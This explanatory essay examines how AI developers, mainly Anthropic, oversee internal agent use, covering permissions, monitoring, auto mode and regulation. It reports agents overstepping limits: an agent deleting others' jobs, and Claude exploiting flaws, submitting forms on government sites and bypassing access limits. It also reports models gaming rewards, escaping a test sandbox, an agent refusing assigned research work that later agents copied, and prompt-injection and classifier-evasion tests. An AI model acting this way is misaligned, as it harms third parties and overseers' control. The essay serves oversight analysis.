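Staff at a developer also give agents unusual access. Anthropic's employees use Claude for research, model training, security work and the safeguards that protect its products. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) acknowledged that the company's Mythos Preview model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under assessment, although it had no permission to manage access controls. A carelessly granted permission may expose a customer database at a software company, but at an AI developer it could also affect the next model, which other organizations will then use.

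At an AI developer, the same people may build the agent, use it every day and set its rules. If a setting causes trouble, they can change the product, whereas the software team in the earlier example can only choose among the modes its vendor offers. But they also have to judge their own habits, and a way of working that suits them may seem safer than it is.

Finally, the safeguards in a product may not cover the staff who make it. Researchers sometimes need to run a model without its usual filters to find out what it can do, so developers need ways to run models with weaker safeguards. It is hard to limit these exceptions to the people and tasks that need them. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than intended.

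### From informal observation to systematic review

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot risk report that mainly described the situation that summer. At the time, the company relied partly on informal monitoring, in which staff noticed odd behavior during their ordinary work, but it also monitored Claude Code automatically. The February 2026 report lists both kinds of monitoring, along with checks on proposed code changes and security monitoring.

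By April, Anthropic was also testing how well its monitoring worked. It had AI models review code changes, and it used systems that could block some actions before they happened. Blocking matters because after-the-fact monitoring can only detect a deletion once the data is gone. Anthropic said its monitoring had improved since February but reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that the same standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable models.

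The August 2026 Risk Report describes a more systematic process, in which automated monitors screen records of internal use and flag the most worrying cases for researchers to read. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a METR staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in this process and found several, some of which Anthropic has fixed. On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents.

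Anthropic also introduced a formal review before staff get a new model. It first released Model 2 internally only in places with better controls. If the first weeks with a new tool shape later habits, as Tyre and Orlikowski's research suggests, those weeks are a good time to have controls in place. But thezvi notes that the review is much shorter than the one before a public release and relies mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

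These reports are more detailed than a company's ordinary public statements, but they may make the growth of oversight look smoother than it was. A control that first appears in April may have existed in February. The reports also begin too late to show a period without formal monitoring. They are better evidence that coverage was still incomplete in August, because Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring did not reach every employee or all use of its most sensitive computing clusters. Habits could therefore continue in some parts of the company after other parts had come under review.

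### Old instructions and the deleted jobs

One incident in the August report happened in such a place. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting further agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The main agent had what Anthropic calls legacy instructions, which led it to start the others without permission checks. One of them then deleted many computing jobs that people had submitted to the cluster.

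Anthropic found out because of the deletion. Its automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use nor the new agents. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but ai.rud.is notes that this cannot be confirmed without a monitoring record.

The old instructions explain why there was no check, but not why the agent chose the wrong jobs. An agent with permission checks could have made the same mistake, but a person or a second model would have had a chance to stop it.

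This is a clear example of inheritance because the employee did not have to decide how much freedom each new agent should have. The instructions already specified it. The software team's old database permission could spread in the same way to scripts and agents that nobody had configured separately. The agents in Xu and Wu's experiments also followed outdated instructions, but at Anthropic doing so had real consequences.

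The case is a less certain example of persistence. The instructions were evidently older than the practice Anthropic wanted and were still in effect at the time of the incident, but it is unclear when they were written. A team setting up agents on a sensitive cluster today would probably not remove the checks, particularly since Claude Code now includes one by default.

Of the four conditions, the one in doubt is whether any control applied to the instructions. Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from starting without checks. If these controls came only after the incident, the instructions remained because nothing had yet required anyone to change them. If a rule against such agents already existed, the case meets all four conditions. The date and wording of the rules for that cluster would show whether one did.

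The incident also cannot show how common such instructions are, because people discovered this one through the visible damage it did. An old instruction that gives agents too much freedom may go unnoticed for years if the agents happen not to break anything. To find such instructions, Anthropic would have to search the instructions themselves, since counting incidents would miss them.

A blocking control has an advantage over such a search because it works even if the old line is still in a file somewhere. The search is still useful alongside a block, because a blocked agent may waste time on an instruction it can no longer carry out, and the instruction could take effect again if somebody later relaxed the block.

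### A decision that spread through a shared notebook

Agents can also pass on choices that no person made. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog article on the August report, describes a research project in which several Claude agents shared a notebook. Their task was to find data that looked harmless but would make a model trained on it behave badly. One agent objected to looking for new methods, decided only to refine existing ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Later agents read the note and did the same.

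The researchers had been following the project mainly through automatic scores and summaries, which looked normal. After three days, somebody noticed that progress was slow and read the notebook.

No early human habit caused this, and the agent may have had a defensible reason to object. But the incident shows how quickly agents can adopt a written choice as their usual practice. A single note changed what later agents did within days, without the teaching or personal example that spread the founders' ideas at Zeiss. Starting a fresh agent would not have removed the choice, because the fresh agent would have read the same notebook.

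### The filter exemption

The second main case in the August report involves outside vendors that Anthropic hires, whose workers talk to its models and give feedback for training. Anthropic's products use *classifiers*, separate AI models that check conversations and can block help with biological weapons. The vendors' conversations ran without these classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people were involved. That averages about 2,660 exchanges per person, so this was routine work rather than an occasional test. The traffic was labeled as internal use, and a setting originally meant for internal testing exempted it from the filters. Nothing recorded what the filters would have caught, which helps explain why the gap lasted so long.

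Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations it had kept. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62, in which Anthropic found no worrying misuse. This is reassuring, but it depends on one model having recognized the relevant conversations among millions. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low," because the earlier assessment had not considered this traffic.

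At first sight, this resembles the old instructions. Somebody created an exception for a small, trusted group, and it later covered tens of thousands of people. The exception made sense for a few employees testing a model, but not for the vendors' workers, whom Anthropic had not vetted itself.

But the exemption probably fails the test for persistence, because it applied to everyone with the label, rather than letting early users keep an old practice while newcomers followed a better one. If Anthropic had hired another vendor in early 2026 and given its traffic the same label, the new vendor's conversations would have gone unfiltered too.

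It is also unclear whether the exemption predates the filters. If the filters began in May 2025, they may have exempted the vendors' traffic from the start. The exemption would then be a gap in a new control, and we would not need an earlier habit to explain it. If the internal-use label predated the filters, the company carried an old distinction between staff and customers into a new system where it no longer worked. The history of the label would show which explanation is right.

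If old exceptions are the problem, a company should list them and give each an expiry date, but if new controls have gaps, it should test each control on every kind of traffic when introducing it. Anthropic could have found this gap in May 2025 by sending a harmless test message through a vendor's account and checking whether the filter responded, whereas a review of old habits might have missed it.

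Most of the other failures in the August report also seem to come more from faulty controls than from old habits. For example, Anthropic found that it had repeatedly trained models on transcripts it meant to exclude, partly because somebody had set up the filters incorrectly and nobody noticed for several model generations. Only the deleted jobs involve instructions that Anthropic calls legacy.

However, the distinction is not always sharp. While investigating another training error, Anthropic found problems caused by messy code that had accumulated over time, and it later stopped changes to that part of its systems for about a month to fix them. Code written in a hurry can make later controls fail even if everyone follows the current rules. A survey of employees' present habits would not detect this effect of the early period.

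### Unintended actions on real websites

The model's own conduct is a more serious rival explanation for the incidents Anthropic disclosed on October 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories, in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or payment, or worked around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

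Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and notified the agencies involved. Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

Both the live web access that people had given the model and the way it behaved once it had that access may have persisted here. An early decision to allow web access could explain why Claude was able to submit a form on a real site, but not why it did so when it should not have.

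The access could meet the test if it was granted when models were less capable and a later rule should have removed it. Anthropic's disclosure does not establish either point. It groups the cases by what Claude did, not by how old each evaluation was or who approved its access. The behavior itself fails the fourth condition, because a new team using the same model with the same access would probably have seen it too.

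Anthropic's explanation of some earlier and more serious incidents shows how hard it is to separate failures of testing from failures of a model's alignment (how well its aims match what its developers intend). On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the German news agency dpa (2026), the company considered them closer to a failure of testing infrastructure and procedures than to a failure of alignment. A month later, Anthropic cited both kinds of failure.

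A testing partner had left internet access open by mistake, and Anthropic had been relying largely on that access being blocked. The company also found that the models were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, and that they may have explained away signs that the systems they were attacking were real. Anthropic gave a similar account in its fuller assessment in September.

Relying on one barrier may have been an old practice that became dangerous as models improved, which Sydow and colleagues would call a rationality shift. Anthropic wrote that its work on overseeing internal agents had failed to cover evaluations, particularly those run by outside partners. Judging by its account, though, no earlier control required more than one barrier, so the practice was unreviewed rather than one that had persisted despite a control.

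OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure seems to have prompted Anthropic to review its own evaluation records, which it began doing two days later, on July 23. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar noted that the earliest incident had occurred in April and gone undetected for about three months. In Tyre and Orlikowski's terms, OpenAI's failure was a discrepant event that seems to have reopened a settled practice at Anthropic.

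To find out whether inherited access or the model's conduct was more important, developers could run the same model in simulated test environments, some old and some newly designed. If it oversteps its limits equally often in both, the model is the main problem. If nearly all the cases occur in old environments with vague instructions, the way people set them up matters more. Cutting off web access will not answer the question, because it stops the actions in either case.

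### Comparison with other developers

The best-known incident at another developer prompted Anthropic's review. In mid-July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, according to dpa. The models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, according to Anthropic's August post.

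OpenAI had a barrier that failed, whereas in Anthropic's July incidents internet access was open from the start. Neither fact shows whether employees had kept an early way of working. Applying the test for persistence would require knowing when OpenAI chose that kind of test environment, what rules it introduced later, and whether a new team would have built the environment differently.

METR's study is more useful for comparing companies because it looked at four developers over the same period. But each company could ask METR to withhold particular findings, and any could have withdrawn without public notice. A developer with embarrassing results would have had more reason to do either, so the published findings may make internal use look safer than it was across the industry. They also concern what agents could do more than how staff habits had changed.

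The cases of inherited instructions and exemptions all come from Anthropic, so they cannot show whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta has the same problems. A company that publishes more about its failures will appear to have more of them. A researcher could compare the developers fairly by asking each one when its staff first used a model as an agent, what permissions they gave it, which controls came later, and how many old permissions those controls removed.

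Outside checks would help because even a candid company can report only the old settings it has found. The Next Web points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not done so.

### Auto mode, from staff habit to customer default

A developer's habits can also spread beyond the company, because its staff decide how the product works for everyone else. One example is Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier approves the agent's actions.

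Anthropic introduced a test version of Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026. *Anthropic вмикає автоматичний режим Клода Кода за замовчуванням* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as writing in August that the product team had used only auto mode for many months and could not imagine going back to permission prompts. By then, auto mode was also the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic.

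On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers still had to choose it, but Anthropic planned to make it their default too. In October, the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on the same three plans.

The sequence fits the idea that a staff habit became a customer default but does not prove it. Customers had their own reasons to want fewer prompts. The company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to turn permission checks off entirely. OpenAI's Codex also has a mode in which a model reviews the agent's actions, so AI developers may have responded to the same complaint in similar ways.

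Auto mode also doesn't meet the test for persistence, because Anthropic made its staff's way of working official rather than telling them to return to prompts and then failing to enforce the rule. Other organizations have similarly approved hidden systems that employees already relied on. Anthropic also uses the classifier, which the product team experiences as freedom from prompts, as a safeguard on some of its most autonomous internal agents.

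### The safety case for auto mode

Anthropic argues that the classifier is at least as safe as an ordinary user who clicks through prompts. Its most direct evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed.

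Using both checks would therefore have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. On these figures, adding human approval to auto mode would stop very few extra commands if the approvers behaved like the testers. Developers working on their own systems may be more careful because they have more to lose.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. A model judged how severe the harm was.

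These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm occurred across all sessions. Suppose, hypothetically, that the safety systems flagged one in 100 manual sessions and three in 100 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear. Anthropic would have to publish the real flagging rates to rule this out. The comparison may also reflect differences in the work users do in each mode.

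Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, so it did not come only from fitting the classifier to known examples.

In another test, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in the material they read. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. When Anthropic's latest models ran with no permission checks, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded, or about two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. The models' own resistance therefore explains nearly all of the result, and the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

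Anthropic's strongest comparison is with people who approve prompts by habit, so human review may still be useful. According to Anthropic, users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. Plans may be easier to disagree with than commands, but the difference suggests that people may judge more carefully when an agent asks them fewer and larger questions. A company could therefore try having its agents ask for approval only of plans and a few high-risk actions.

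Experience inside Anthropic gives the safety case more limited support. The company describes three actions that auto mode stopped there. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed hundreds of processors' worth of training work. This resembles the incident with the old instructions, when no check was in place to stop the agent.

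Three successes chosen by the company don't show how many harmful actions the classifier missed. Anthropic also has other protections around its agents, including monitoring of internal use, isolated environments and automated review of changes to infrastructure code. A small company that installs Claude Code may have none of these. Its staff would get the same permission mode as Anthropic's engineers, but other checks would be less likely to catch a mistake that the classifier missed.

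Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Administrators can choose another default or turn auto mode off, but an organization that hasn't yet written rules for agents is unlikely to do either. Its early, informal users will now usually start by working with agents the way Anthropic's staff already did.

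## What it takes to change a practice that has set

In April 2026, Anthropic set aside some of its normal work to improve the quality of the tasks it used to train its models and the security of its computers. Problems in both areas had grown along with the company. Anthropic described the two efforts on August 31, after the July incidents had exposed gaps in them. The company chose what to report, but its account includes some of the drawbacks and failures as well as the results.

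### A month without changes

Anthropic trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. A task, its tools and the program that scores the result make up a training environment. If the scoring is faulty, a model may earn rewards by cheating, for example by fooling the scoring program instead of doing the task.

An automated system already reviewed all environments before and during training, but a person had to judge each one it flagged. By spring 2026, staff were building environments faster than Anthropic could vet them, so the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and asked the environments' owners to test and repair them.

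A freeze helps because new faults stop arriving while people fix the old ones. Suppose staff add 100 environments a week and reviewers can check 80, so the backlog grows by 20 a week. In a four-week freeze, the reviewers can clear 320 environments from the backlog. Afterward, the backlog starts growing again unless reviewing has become faster, so the rebuilt review process probably mattered more than the freeze.

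During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings. It put them back into use only after their owners had fixed them, and every fixed environment needed a new certification. Many of the faulty environments may have been only weeks old, so the 10% doesn't measure how much early practice had persisted.

Some faults also survived the effort. Reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training too long. Other faults never triggered a warning. The new certification could not catch either kind because it applied only to environments that somebody had already fixed.

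Anthropic tested how much such faults can matter by training a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree, which the company credits largely to its work on the environments. But the experiment concentrated the faults in one model's training, so it does not show how much harm a few missed environments would do among many sound ones.

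Developers can sometimes correct a model more quickly by going back to an earlier saved copy. Anthropic did this in February, undoing three days of training after it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. A company can restore old settings in the same way, but it can't restore its employees' old habits like this.

### Moving 150 engineers to security

Anthropic began the security effort in early April, when it judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Its staff were using agents on a scale that its access controls and monitoring had not been built for. The table shows four of the steps it took.

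| Step | What it removed | What it cost | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Competition from their usual work | A pause in most new product features | Evaluations, above all those run by outside partners |
| Blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters by default | Connections that nobody had chosen to allow | Time to find and permit the connections still needed | Partners' systems |
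| Cutting the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data | Access that people and programs held permanently | Delays when somebody needs access again | Accounts that kept their access |
| Setting exit criteria for each team | The option of returning to normal work too early | A longer absence from that work | Anything the criteria left out |

Anthropic published no figures for the last three rows, so those entries are inferences. The first entry clearly took a lot of work. If the 150 engineers spent an average of two months on it, their work added up to 300 months, or 25 years. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security.

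Blocking traffic by default across a whole cluster changes more than a rule for new projects would, because it also affects programs already running there unless somebody exempts them. When the cloud providers changed their defaults, they left existing cases alone.

The exit criteria addressed a different problem, which is that people tend to return to ordinary work before they finish a repair. Most teams had met their criteria by early summer, but Anthropic did not publish the criteria, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding they were.

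A large effort can thoroughly change the practices it examines and still leave others untouched. At Anthropic, evaluations remained the main gap. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally had automated systems review only a sample of transcripts afterward. After the July incidents, it paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments. This was its second interruption in about four months. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that OpenAI had also committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its own incident.

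### A procedure for agent permissions

Few organizations can move 150 engineers, but a team can apply much of the same approach to its agents on a smaller scale:

1. **List what exists.** The list should cover permission rules, access keys, connectors, scheduled scripts and any line in an instruction file that gives an agent more freedom. It should come from a search of machines and accounts, because people forget what they set up, and it should include outside partners.
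2. **Name an owner.** Each permission needs a person who can explain what it is for. If nobody will own it, the team should turn it off.
3. **Give each permission an end date.** An agent's access to a customer database might last 30 days, and its right to run harmless read-only commands six months.
4. **Apply the new default to old cases.** If new agents start without network access, existing agents should lose it on a set date too.
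5. **Require fresh approval.** Somebody other than the owner should decide whether to renew a permission, based on its current use.

The second and fifth steps resemble what the EU expects of AI developers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four separate responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. A software team can cover these with two people but not one, because a developer who both owns and approves a permission will probably renew it.

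The team could base the approval itself on four questions that Anthropic's security staff use. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by the company's deputy chief information security officer, lists them: what untrusted content the agent reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause, and whether anyone can see what it did.

Anthropic's account covers most of these steps but not end dates. The company's reviewers had to find a fault in an environment before it was removed from training. A permission with an end date lapses unless somebody makes a case for keeping it, so the team can remove permissions that nobody remembers.

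### The procedure applied to 200 permissions

Suppose the software team has 200 stored permissions. Listing each one and finding its owner takes three minutes, or 10 hours for all 200. The team then announces a date when each permission will lapse unless somebody asks to keep it. People make a good case for 80, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, or about 13 hours. Of the 120 that lapse, six turn out to support something still in use, such as a monthly billing job. Diagnosing and restoring each takes two hours, or 12 hours for all six.

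The first round therefore takes about 35 hours, only about eight fewer than listing all 200 permissions and reviewing each one individually. If 12 of the lapsed permissions were still in use instead of six, the first round would take 47 hours, longer than the individual review. The team can reduce this risk by checking logs for recent use, and by disabling permissions for a month before deleting them so that restoring one takes minutes.

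What happens next depends mostly on how many permissions people renew. Suppose the team adds 10 permissions a month and repeats the review every six months. The table shows how many it would have just before each review, not counting the few it restored.

| Review | No end dates | 40% renewed each time | 90% renewed each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| After 6 months | 260 | 140 | 240 |
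| After 12 months | 320 | 116 | 276 |
| After 18 months | 380 | 106 | 308 |

At 40%, the number of permissions settles at about 100, but at 90% it keeps growing until it reaches about 600, even though every permission has an end date.

Careless renewal would also look better to a manager who considers only the hours spent. At ten minutes each, the 225 renewals in the 40% case take about 37 hours over the four reviews. A reviewer who spends one minute on each of the 922 renewals in the 90% case needs only about 15 hours.

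As with approval prompts, a high renewal rate doesn't prove carelessness. The team could test for carelessness by adding a few requests that a careful reviewer should refuse, such as one for a project that has ended, and counting how many are approved.

### Why a new model is a good reason for a review

A permission can become riskier even if nobody changes it. Clinton describes an agent that Anthropic built to help with technical emergencies. It could read system logs, post in Slack and draft documents. In November 2025, the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 but kept the same tools, permissions and instructions.

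Soon afterward, during an emergency, the agent found the cause of the problem before the person responsible arrived. It used Slack to ask another agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into use, so the remaining control worked. But nobody who gave the agent permission to post in Slack had considered that it could use that permission to get code written.

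This is a single case, and Anthropic chose to publish one that ended well. It still shows why an approval based on what the old model could do may not be valid for the new one. Clinton concludes that companies should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on what they believe the current model can't do. Companies may also remove elaborate instructions that a better model no longer needs, along with any safeguards written into them.

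A model release is also a convenient time to review permissions, because the team has to test the new model anyway and everyone who uses the agent is affected on the same day. People are already reconsidering how they work, as they do after other disruptions that reopen a settled practice. The team could let the riskiest permissions lapse whenever it changes models, and keep a calendar date for the rest in case it stays with one model for a long time.

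Frequent releases could make such reviews as tiresome as permission prompts, so minor updates should probably not trigger one. The list still has to stay current between reviews. Clinton argues that reviewing a risk register quarterly is too slow for systems that change this fast, and suggests that an agent could help maintain it, while people with the authority to accept a risk still decide whether to do so.

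### The case against controlling agents early

Organizations can't easily avoid all this work by setting good rules before habits form. The reason is a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

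An early rule can be wrong and still become a fixed habit. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every agent command that reaches the network. Its auditors check for these approvals, its managers report how many there were, and the company promises them to customers in its contracts. A year later, the company learns that people approve nearly everything without reading it and that a different check would work better. By then, replacing the rule means changing the audits, reports and contracts as well.

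Strict early rules can also lead employees to hide their use of agents. Clinton writes that when companies refuse requests, employees adopt agents unofficially, and security staff then have no record of what the agents do and usually no way to turn them off. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when companies approve them, but several of the Australian managers had the same worry about blocking chatbots.

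A third objection is that people learn what a tool is good for by trying it. At Anthropic, agents now regularly ask other agents for repairs during emergencies. A rule against communication between agents would have prevented that discovery. The company's compliance staff, who are not engineers, also built their own agents on an internal platform where the security team could see them.

These objections apply more to detailed, permanent rules than to early control in general. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse. A company could begin with a few light rules: agents may read most things and change files in an isolated copy, the company logs what they do, and every permission expires after 90 days. Developers can still experiment, and the company learns what they need by seeing which permissions they ask to renew. In Arthur's model, too, mild controls work best before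 one practice has a long lead.

Unlike permissions, restrictions should not expire automatically. Each should have a review date but stay in force until somebody decides to change it. Somebody will complain if an agent loses access because a forgotten permission expired, but nobody may notice that a forgotten ban on deleting production data has expired until the data is gone.

This answer has weaknesses. Light rules protect poorly against rare, irreversible accidents, so a company has to decide in advance which actions to forbid completely, when it knows least about them. Renewal can become a formality, as the 90% case shows. Developers who dislike early end dates may copy a key where the review won't find it. Anthropic's experience doesn't show whether expiry works, because the company relied on a large, one-time effort by people it had released from other duties.

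### What the law requires for internal use

The main laws on this subject apply to AI developers, not to ordinary companies that use agents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) rewrote that state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to closely resemble California's law, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

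The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI developers, and following a voluntary code of practice is one way to show that they meet them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models that pose "systemic risk", the code's term for the risk of very large-scale harm.

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on internal use | The developer must publish how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use | The same, but in detail | A developer may use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable |
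| Regular reports | A summary of any internal-use risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule | An updated report at least every six months on its most capable models on the market, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

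Both state laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a very capable model trained with less would fall outside them. Any developer of a covered model must report serious incidents, but the other duties in the table apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The incident at Anthropic in which old instructions led to the deletion of computing jobs would probably not have been reportable under either law.

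An earlier version of the California bill would have made the assessments public, but lawmakers replaced this with confidential summaries of internal risk to the state's emergency office, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The same changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a developer breaks its own published framework.

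New York also has a rule that works like an end date. A large developer needs a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state, and must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. But the statement mainly covers the company's ownership, offices and contacts, not its agents' permissions.

New York is still building the capacity to enforce the RAISE Act. Its new AI office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On November 17, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, and developers can already register (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

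The EU is further along. Since August 2, 2026, its authorities have been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

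The code comes closest to requiring the kind of review that old permissions need. Developers who sign it agree to authorize only the people and software that need access to an unreleased model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and to check those authorizations at least every six months. They also have to update their report on a model when its tools or use change materially. But these duties cover the security and assessment of the model itself, and do not require a review of every permission employees have given their agents.

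It is less clear how far the EU rules apply to a model that its developer never releases. The code's full risk assessment comes before a model goes on the market, and a purely internal model never does. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that such models may still fall under the AI Act. This matters in practice because OpenAI found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face.

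The code also has a form of grandfathering. A developer can do less testing on a new model if it is about as safe as a reference model. A reference model must normally have passed the full risk assessment, but one released before the code's publication can qualify without it if the developer knows the model well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.
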